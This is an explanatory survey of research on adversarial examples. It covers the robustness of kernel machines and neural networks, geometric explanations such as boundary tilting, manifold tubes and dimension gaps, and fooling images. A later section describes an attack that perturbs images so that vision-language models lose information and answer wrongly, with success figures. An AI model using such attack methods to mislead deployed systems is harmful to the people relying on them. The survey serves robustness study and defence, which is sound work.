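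With ten classes, ordinary gradient descent lowers the leading class's score but may lower the runner-up's too, leaving their order unchanged. Han and Rubinstein instead followed the gradient of the quotient f₁/f₂, where f₁ is the leading score and f₂ is the runner-up's. Against digit classifiers with γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%.

The successful attacks changed pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a total of about 18 on average. To fool linear SVMs, the same attack had to change pixels by a total of 19 to 21. The RBF boundary was therefore about as close as a linear SVM's, and the earlier 24% reflected a weak attack. Images made against one RBF machine also fooled another, trained on different digits, 65% to 72% of the time.

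The quotient method cannot be used with two classes, because f₁ = −f₂ and the quotient is therefore constant, with zero gradient. The two-class success rates above have therefore not been checked with a better attack of this kind. The method also works less well when the runner-up's score is negative. On a second set of digits, where that score was negative, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 38% for gradient descent.

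### The 2026 comparison with neural networks

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) published a much larger comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. Their main datasets, each with ten classes, contain small grey-scale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten digits (QMNIST). They also ran a few tests on colour images from SVHN and CIFAR-10 and on three tabular datasets.

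They trained kernel machines with three loss functions: squared error (kernel ridge regression), the SVM's loss, and logistic loss, which is standard for neural networks. The kernels were the Gaussian (RBF) and the Laplacian, which decays with distance rather than squared distance. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the best accuracy on unaltered validation data. They attacked every image model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoPGD, a version that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

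The table gives accuracies in percent for ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 8/255 and 20/255. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and WideResNet, a much larger one, were both trained conventionally.

| | FashionMNIST, 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
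| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are far more accurate than the networks at both budgets. On KMNIST, both networks are slightly to clearly better at 8/255, and only the Laplacian machines beat LeNet-5 at 20/255. WideResNet loses accuracy faster than LeNet-5 as the budget grows, so LeNet-5's small size does not explain the kernels' advantage.

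Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation budget of 40/255. An adversarially trained LeNet-5 kept 28.0%, and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%. But those networks had been trained against a budget of 16/255, so the test allowed perturbations two and a half times as large as those in their training. Gaussian ridge regression, which used the same kernel as the logistic regression, kept only 12.5%.

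Yadav and colleagues also examined two variants of the standard kernel machine. One, the Recursive Feature Machine, learns which input directions matter. It repeatedly trains a kernel machine, averages the outer products of the score's gradients over the training points, and uses the resulting matrix to stretch the inputs along the directions in which the score changes most. This can raise accuracy but also make attacks easier. On SVHN, it raised one Gaussian machine's accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

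Random feature classifiers replace the kernel with a large number of random functions of the input, which makes them faster on large datasets. In tests with up to 60,000 features, classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel became more robust as the number of features grew. An earlier theorem had linked more features to less robustness. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the theorem is too pessimistic because it assumes that the features are spread equally in all directions.

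The advantage is less clear beyond simple images. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five two-class problems. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet-5 did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ₂ attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks.

The attack on tabular data kept the altered records plausible. When predicting income from census data, the neural network kept 61.3% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.03, compared with 45.4% for ridge regression and 33.7% for the Recursive Feature Machine. On a phishing dataset, the Recursive Feature Machine was clearly the most robust, but ridge regression was no better than the network at the two smaller budgets. On bank marketing data, ridge regression was the most robust at every budget.

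### Whether stalled gradients explain the kernels' advantage

Yadav and colleagues added a black-box attack called SPSA to check for misleading gradients. SPSA randomly raises or lowers each pixel by a tiny amount, then makes the opposite change, and compares the two losses. Averaging the results over 16 or more random patterns gives an estimate of the gradient. If this rough estimate leads to more errors than the exact gradient does, the exact gradient must be misleading.

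The check showed that the gradient attack had overstated the robustness of the random feature classifiers with a Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST, one of them kept 84.6% accuracy at 8/255 under the gradient attack, but only 30.1% under SPSA. At 20/255 the figures were 81.1% and 8.6%. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the random functions, some of which oscillate so fast that the exact gradient at a point mostly reflects local oscillations.

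SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack against all the other models. At 20/255, for example, Laplacian ridge regression on KMNIST kept 83.4% accuracy under SPSA and 69.5% under the gradient attack. Yadav and colleagues conclude that gradient masking, in which gradients mislead an attack, does not affect these models.

This rules out ripples, but not the kind of stall that Han and Rubinstein found. SPSA estimates the slope from points whose pixels differ from the current image by at most 0.001. In the example on the line with γ = 1, it would also find that the score falls to the left and, like gradient descent, would move away from the boundary. The score in that example is smooth, so even if the loss is smooth, as Yadav and colleagues expect, their attacks could still overestimate the kernels' robustness, which they consider unlikely.

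Other results are mixed. At 40/255, the gradient attack reduced accuracy on FashionMNIST to 3.2% for Laplacian ridge regression and 0.01% for the Gaussian SVM, so for these two models it does reach the boundary for nearly every image, though perhaps not by the shortest route. Laplacian logistic regression, however, still had 30.6%. Narrower Laplacian kernels also gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, a pattern that turned out to be an artefact in the 2017 experiments. For Gaussian logistic regression, the printed SPSA comparison covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the 73.4% occurred.

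The kernels' figures are therefore upper bounds that a better attack could lower, perhaps by a lot. The 2026 study used none of the existing adaptive attacks for such models, which include the quotient method, the density term and transfer from a substitute. It cites an earlier thesis that found Gaussian SVMs were not robust.

### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels exactly

A flexible enough kernel machine can fit every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Suppose the score is about 1 throughout a region, but one training point there is wrongly labeled −1. To fit that label, the machine adds a bump of −2 · exp(−γr²) to the score, where r is the distance from the point. The score is then negative wherever r is less than √(log 2 / γ), which is about 2.6 for γ = 0.1 and 0.26 for γ = 10.

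A narrow kernel makes this patch of errors so small that ordinary test inputs rarely land in it. But an attacker only needs an input close enough to be moved into the patch. If inputs are spread evenly over 20 dimensions and the attacker can move them by up to the patch's radius, the region open to attack has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the patch's volume. Wrong labels can therefore harm robust accuracy much more than ordinary accuracy.

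*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for regression, where a model predicts a number. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. In settings where linear models can do this, a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, cannot make both the ordinary error and the error under attack small, whatever its strength. In a more general setting, fitting the noise makes the model vulnerable even when the true function is robust.

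Yadav and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be robust even when they fit the training data exactly or nearly so, because their ridge regression machines fit it this closely and still resist attacks. The theorem concerns noisy data, and they did not add wrong labels to their training sets, so their result does not contradict it. In their tests, a strong ridge penalty improved robustness to large changes on the three grey-scale datasets but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

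### Adversarial training of kernel machines

Adversarial training is harder for a kernel machine than for a neural network. The usual theory guarantees that the best score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, but this no longer holds when training also depends on the score at altered inputs. Yadav and colleagues avoid the problem with an approximation. Close to a training point, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. For two classes and the logistic loss, they therefore minimise

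Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε · Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2) · ‖f‖²,

where ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is that sum and ‖f‖ measures how complex the score function is. The solution adds up similarities to the training points and also the slopes of those similarities. With two classes the problem is convex, so it has no false minima, but with more classes it is not.

On KMNIST, a Gaussian machine trained in this way for a budget of 16/255 correctly classified 88.4% of unaltered images and 82.4% of images altered by up to 20/255. Training is slow. On FashionMNIST it took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the same type of machine without this method. The machine's robustness also needs an especially careful check, because the penalty flattens the score around the training points and may leave gradients too small to guide a gradient attack.

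Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, made the problem easier by changing what the attacker may alter. A kernel corresponds to a map φ that sends each input into a space of features, where the score is linear: f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. Their attacker adds a vector d of length at most δ to φ(x) instead of changing x. The worst choice of d is parallel to f and shifts the prediction by δ‖f‖. For a squared error, the highest loss that the attacker can cause is therefore

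(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

A series of ordinary ridge regressions solves the training problem without an inner search. The formula also bounds the damage from real changes to the input. With an RBF kernel, moving x by a distance r moves φ(x) by √(2 − 2·exp(−γr²)), so the bound covers every r for which this is at most δ. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, r can be up to about 0.22. The bound applies only to the loss on the training examples, and a small loss there does not ensure a small one on new inputs.

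Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on regression problems, including predicting the age of abalones, a kind of shellfish, from physical measurements. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Without an attack, ordinary kernel ridge regression and their method at its default setting both scored 0.57. When an attacker could change each measurement by up to 0.1, their method scored 0.13 and kernel ridge regression scored −0.16.

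Models trained directly on altered inputs scored only −0.11 to −0.14 under the same attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that searching for the worst input makes that training problem harder to solve well. Raising δ to 0.1 in their method improved the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the score on unaltered data to 0.38. They leave extending the method to classification for future work.

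## Directions in which the training data do not vary

A region without training data can begin very close to every training point. In the two-feature example, raising the second feature from zero to just over 0.2 was enough to make classifier B fail. Photographs hardly vary along thousands of combinations of pixels, and collecting more photographs of the same kind would not add that variation. The damage an attacker can do by changing a photograph along these combinations depends on how strongly the classifier's score responds to such changes.

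### Tilted boundaries in linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, begin by objecting to the linearity argument. The combined effect of many small changes on the score w·x grows with the number of inputs, but the score itself grows too, so their ratio need not change. They trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the digits, they had to move the small images by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

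In their own explanation, a boundary can separate the classes well and still lie close to the data. Let z be a direction in which the data do not vary, and let θ be the angle by which the classifier's weight vector leans towards z. Classifier B, for example, is classifier A after a tilt of 79 degrees. If θ increases from θ₁ to θ₂, every score (measured as a distance from the boundary) is multiplied by cos θ₂ / cos θ₁. No score changes sign, so the classifier gives the same answers on all data of this kind, but every point is closer to the boundary.

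A little variance along z makes little difference. If the data follow a normal distribution, with variance v_z along z and v along the rest of the weight vector, the tilt changes the answer for a share

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

of the inputs. If v is a million times v_z, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. It also brings the boundary about six times closer.

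Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black or white. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise, and an attacker could reach its boundary only by turning the right half visibly grey. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the SVM's weight vector stayed within 3 degrees of the line between the two class averages. Without the penalty, it turned by 87 degrees to fit every noise image, and barely visible changes could fool the SVM. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the angle between the weight vector and that line from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

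The penalty works only if it applies to pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that every direction had the same variance, a penalised SVM still had an error rate of only 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. The rescaling had magnified directions that contained only rounding errors.

In the experiments on digits, the SVMs tilted towards directions with little variance but never towards directions with none. The weight vector of a linear SVM is a sum of differences between training points, so it has no component in a direction in which the points never differ. Classifier B therefore cannot be an SVM, although gradient descent can produce it. Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting also causes a nonlinear form of tilting in deep networks, but did not test this.

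### The tube around the data manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) extended the geometry to curved data. Suppose each class occupies its own k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can reach every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has d dimensions even when k is small, just as a tube around a curve in ordinary space is three-dimensional. A classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold can be wrong in much of the tube, and more directions lead off the manifold into the tube as the codimension d − k increases.

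Adversarial training covers balls of radius ε around the n training points. For data on a flat or curved surface with area S, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper limit on the share of the tube inside these balls becomes

2πnε² / (dS).

One test problem consists of two parallel squares with sides of 20, a distance of 2 apart. With a grid of 450 training points, every point on the squares is within a distance of 1 of a training point. In 500 dimensions, however, balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most 0.7% of the region within a distance of 1 of the squares.

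A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point, needs fewer examples. Let r be the shortest distance from the data to the surface halfway between the classes, and suppose every point of the manifold lies within δ of a training point. An input in the tube of its class is at most ε + δ from a training point of that class and at least 2r − ε from the other class. The classifier is therefore right throughout the tube if δ ≤ 2(r − ε). A method that guarantees correct answers only within r of each training point needs δ ≤ r − ε, which is half that limit.

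Halving the spacing takes many more training points when the dimension is high. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension k, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points. For k = 20, the estimated dimension of a CIFAR-10 class, that is about 1,000 times as many. This is a worst-case result, because the ball-based method may give any answer outside the balls. A real network's answers change gradually, so many of them will still be right a little outside the balls.

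Experiments on the two squares still agreed with the prediction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks with a budget of 1, then found adversarial examples within smaller budgets. Smaller changes were enough to cause errors when the codimension was higher. Networks trained on 6,498 points were more robust than those trained on 450, but less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450 points, which made no errors.

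They also trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles in spaces with more and more dimensions. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of dimensions grew. Most of the adversarial changes were nearly perpendicular to the circles, but geometry alone makes most random directions nearly perpendicular too when the space has many more dimensions than the circles.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
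|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the networks were clearly more sensitive to changes that move a point off the circle. At codimension 500, the 93% figure is not evidence that they were especially vulnerable to changes in those directions.

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an attack with changes of up to half the brightness range reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same images. A different attack, which moved digits away from their neighbours in the right class and towards those in other classes, did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier, but some of the resulting images had begun to look like the wrong digit. The guarantee for nearest neighbours also requires dense training data, and the number of points needed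 grows exponentially with k.

### Weights that training never changes

The geometry allows errors near the data but doesn't explain why a network would make them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that one cause is the random weights a network has when training begins.

They assume that the data lie in a linear subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ unused directions perpendicular to P. The network has m hidden neurons and the score

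N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

whose sign determines the class. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent trains the weight vectors wᵢ, whose entries start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d.

For a training example x with label y = ±1 and loss L(y·N(x)), the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · x

if neuron i is active, and zero otherwise. This is a multiple of x, which lies in P, so every training step moves wᵢ within P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. It has no effect on any training or test input in P, because ŵᵢ·x is zero there.

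Outside P it does have an effect. At a point x₀ in P where s neurons are active, the gradient of the score in the unused directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those neurons. Each ŵᵢ has ℓ independent components with variance 1/d, and each uᵢ² is 1/m, so the squared length of this sum is about sℓ/(md). Theorem 4.1 turns the estimate into a guarantee: with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of the gradient in the unused directions is at least

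√( sℓ / (2md) ).

Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10, with 2,856 unused directions and half of its neurons active. The gradient is then at least √(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)), or about 0.48. If it stayed at 0.48 throughout, a step of length 2.1 would cancel a score of 1. This is slightly longer than the 1.74 that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. A random step of the same length in the unused directions would typically change the score by only 0.02.

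Random weights alone can make a network vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved that small changes to the input can greatly change the output of untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and Gaussian weights. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, part of each weight vector remains random even after training.

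A steep gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary, since neurons can switch on or off along the way. Theorem 5.1 is therefore proved by constructing a change to the input that reverses the classifier's answer. To lower a positive score, the attacker adds the vectors ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative output weights, subtracts those of all neurons with positive output weights, and scales the result. When ℓ is much larger than m, these random vectors are almost perpendicular. Adding ŵᵢ to the network's input then raises the input to neuron i and hardly affects the other neurons, so the full change activates neurons with negative output weights more strongly and those with positive output weights less. The same direction works for every point in P with a positive score, and the opposite direction works for every point in P with a negative score.

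The theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32 · (m − 1) · log(m²d).

With a probability of at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), the change then reverses the sign of the score, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/s′) · √(d/ℓ),

where s′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer.

The theorem applies only to narrow networks. With 3,072 inputs, it requires at least 2,730 unused directions for a network with eight hidden neurons and 3,181 for one with nine. With 2,856 unused directions, it therefore covers at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of their proof technique.

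The bound on the length is also loose at this size. If two of the eight neurons are active and oppose the answer, the bound for a score of 1 is 47, nearly as long as the diagonal of the box that contains all CIFAR-10 images, which is about 55. The theorem is more informative about how the length scales. If the shares of unused directions and of active opposing neurons stay fixed as d grows, the bound depends only on the score, while the length of a typical input grows like √d. For training points closest to the boundary, the score grows very slowly with d, because the gradient of the logistic loss almost vanishes once the score is large.

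Real images fit the assumption only approximately. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along them. In CIFAR-10, the first 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and the first 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so training changes the weights along them too. But their average variance is about 250 times smaller than that of the first 216, so gradient descent has a much weaker signal along them. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

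### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

If the random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. For initial weights with standard deviation β, Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient in the unused directions is almost certainly at most

β · √(2sℓ/m).

In the CIFAR-10 example, the standard choice β = 1/√d gives a limit of 0.96. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers the limit to 0.012.

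L2 regularisation has a similar effect during training. It adds (λ/2)·Σ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss, so a training step of size η multiplies each ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ. The data contribute no gradient to ŵᵢ, so after T steps it has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With ηλ = 0.0001, ŵᵢ takes about 43,600 steps to shrink to the level that the smaller initial weights gave in the example.

Both remedies moved the boundary away from the data in experiments with 7 points on a line and 25 points on a plane. Melamed and colleagues then tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks with 784 inputs. One dataset was points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other was MNIST digits reduced to their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors and attacked 200 points each time. With smaller initial weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks limited to the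 unused directions had to move the points further.

Attacks within the data subspace had to move an image about as far as before, so the remedy does not address errors there. The experiment used reduced digits, which lie exactly in a subspace, as the theory requires. It therefore does not show how much using smaller weights would help on unmodified images, where the low-variance directions also carry some information.

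### The dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover initial weights are the main cause. They rely on an earlier theorem that once a network trained with the logistic loss fits its data well enough, its weights grow without limit, and each weight vector eventually points along a weighted sum of training points. The weight components in unused directions keep their size while the rest grow, so their share of the weights tends to zero.

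This argument applies to training that continues indefinitely. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops much earlier, when the gradients have become tiny. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights still matter in practice.

Haldar and colleagues propose another mechanism, using a model in which the data form low-dimensional clusters, each with its own random shift in the full input space. The off-manifold coordinates are nearly constant within a cluster but differ between clusters, so they help to identify the class and training gives them weight. For inputs from the data, these weights act like constant terms in the score, but an attacker can change the coordinates at will.

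One theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks at the end of training, with cluster centres almost perpendicular to each other. It sets upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack that depend on the dimension gap, which is the number of input dimensions minus the number that the data use. As the gap grows, the limit for off-manifold attacks on the largest change to any single input coordinate falls to zero. The limit on their Euclidean length falls at first and then levels off at a value similar to, or somewhat above, the limit for on-manifold attacks, so the theorem gives off-manifold attacks no clear advantage by that measure.

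Haldar and colleagues put a grey border around MNIST digits to widen the gap without adding information. A three-pixel border raises the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. The Euclidean length of a successful attack fell as the border widened and then levelled off, as predicted.

They also trained networks to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. From the smallest images to the largest, the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the dimension of the data, by one estimate, rose only from 21 to 23. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The number of inputs explains part of this, since 25 times as many inputs allow a change with five times the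 Euclidean length. The grey borders are better evidence, because they also made the attack easier when the change was measured by Euclidean length.

Tanay and Griffin found that a higher resolution made no difference to their linear SVMs. Their training data varied in every direction because they had added a little noise to every pixel. Even without the noise, a linear SVM would have given no weight to directions in which the data did not vary.

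In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation improved robustness only slightly, as one would expect if training itself had given weight to the off-manifold coordinates.

### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation for why the boundary lies so close to the data. As an illustration, red and blue training points might be scattered over a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. A boundary could separate them by cutting through the sheet wherever the colour changes, but this would require many complicated walls. It is simpler for the boundary to run along the sheet and bend slightly, passing below the red points and above the blue ones. In this model, training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet ("clinging") and then forms the shallow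 bends ("dimpling").

A short step through the sheet to the other side of the boundary then produces an adversarial example. The step looks like noise because it is almost perpendicular to the direction of any real image of the other class. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the attacker has to take a longer step.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two-layer networks with 4,000 hidden neurons. In one experiment, the data lay on a plane at height 0.5 inside a cube, and the boundary first approached the plane, then bent around the points. The third coordinate was always 0.5, so its weights received a gradient and could shift the boundary, much like the cluster shifts in the model of Haldar and colleagues. This is consistent with the proof by Melamed and colleagues that training cannot change the weights perpendicular to the data, because that proof requires the unused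 coordinates to be zero.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to a deep network's decision boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The fall is consistent with clinging. But the distance was already small before training, which means that much of the closeness did not come from training.

Shamir and colleagues estimated directions along the manifold of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Small changes to the list move the reconstructed image roughly along the manifold. The first two rows of the table show the full length of an adversarial change divided by the length of its on-manifold part, so a higher number means that the change is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. The last two rows show the distance that restricted attacks needed, as a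 multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio, adversarial changes | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Length ratio, random changes | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance, on-manifold attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Distance, off-manifold attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

On-manifold attacks had to move images about four to six times as far, and they made meaningful changes, such as giving an aeroplane the colours of a bird. Shamir and colleagues take the difference in distance as support for their model. But adversarial changes were closer to perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10. If the score is roughly linear over such short distances, the distance multiple for an on-manifold attack should equal the length ratio in the first row, and the measured values are close to it.

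The networks were therefore not consistently more sensitive to a single off-manifold direction than to a single on-manifold one. Off-manifold attacks succeed sooner mainly because there are many more off-manifold directions to combine. This fits the codimension argument better than the claim that training makes scores change especially steeply perpendicular to the manifold.

The autoencoder's estimate of the manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions differed from the original images by an average Euclidean distance of 7.88, while the adversarial changes had a length of about 0.3. So the directions it finds near a reconstruction may not be those of the true manifold at the original image.

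### Weak directions inside vision-language models

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, studies directions to which the network barely responds, instead of directions in which the training data do not vary. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the layer almost erases the part of its input that lies along a direction with a singular value near zero. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that alters an image so that its internal representation moves towards these weak directions, and the next layer then passes on less information about the image.

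They asked three models what was shown in each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the answers before and after attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.002 to 0.005. One measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two sequences of words. The new attack lowered this score by a further 31% to 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, up to 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 3% on Gemma 3, compared with the strongest rival attack. Pushing representations towards the strongest directions instead did little damage on Qwen2.5-VL.

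An existing attack that does not target weak directions also moved representations towards them in some layers, though not in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. Weak directions may therefore also contribute to ordinary attacks.

These weak directions have almost no influence on the next layer, and the attack works by hiding the image in them. They differ from the unused directions of Melamed and colleagues, along which the data never vary but to which the score responds strongly. The two kinds could coincide only if training had shrunk the weights along the unused directions, which, according to Melamed and colleagues, gradient descent does not do without regularisation.

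Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of near-zero singular values, but by their own counts LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 27.7% of the layers they examined in LLaVA-1.5, 24.9% in Qwen2.5-VL and 12.2% in Gemma 3. The low figure for Gemma 3 fits the small effect on that model, but LLaVA-1.5 was much less affected than Qwen2.5-VL.

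## How much of the input space a network assigns to each class

Photographs fill almost none of the input space, but a classifier also labels the rest, often with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) demonstrated this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm kept the image to which a network gave the highest confidence, mutated it at random, and replaced it whenever a mutant scored higher. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked like static but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

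A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, the median confidence over the thousand classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had images with confidence above 99%. A second version of the algorithm produced regular patterns and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, so the network's confidence was not entirely arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained digit classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. The retrained networks recognised those images, but the algorithm found new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

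In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual attack by changing photographs so much that people could hardly classify them, while lowering the network's loss on the original class. When they allowed changes of up to 80 of the 255 brightness levels, the network under attack still assigned the original label to about 91% of 1,000 images altered by their best method. Three other networks assigned that label to fewer than 5% of the same images. Far from real photographs, the region assigned to a class therefore differs greatly between networks.

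### Perceptual manifolds

These experiments prove that such images exist but not how much of the input space they fill. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

the set of all images that the network assigns to c with a confidence above 0.9. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To draw a sample from the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c | x) upwards, clipping pixel values to the permitted range, until the confidence passes 0.9. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

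The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal components:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the samples vary equally along m directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is m.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the second distance exceeds the first by more than a factor μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first in about 15% of cases. In 500 dimensions this practically never happens. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high estimates as lower bounds.

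| | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, network | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, bedrooms and similar scenes | 150,528 | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |
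| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose internal representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to that of a text prompt. The set of images for the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about the same dimension as the sets for meaningful prompts, and all the samples looked like noise. But real photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple prompt such as "an image of a cat". The 0.6 threshold therefore selects images that match the prompt far better than photographs do, rather than the images CLIP would normally assign to the class.

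Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The same was true of networks trained on ImageNet. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still 25 times that of natural images. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from every class looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these classes looked recognisably like the animals.

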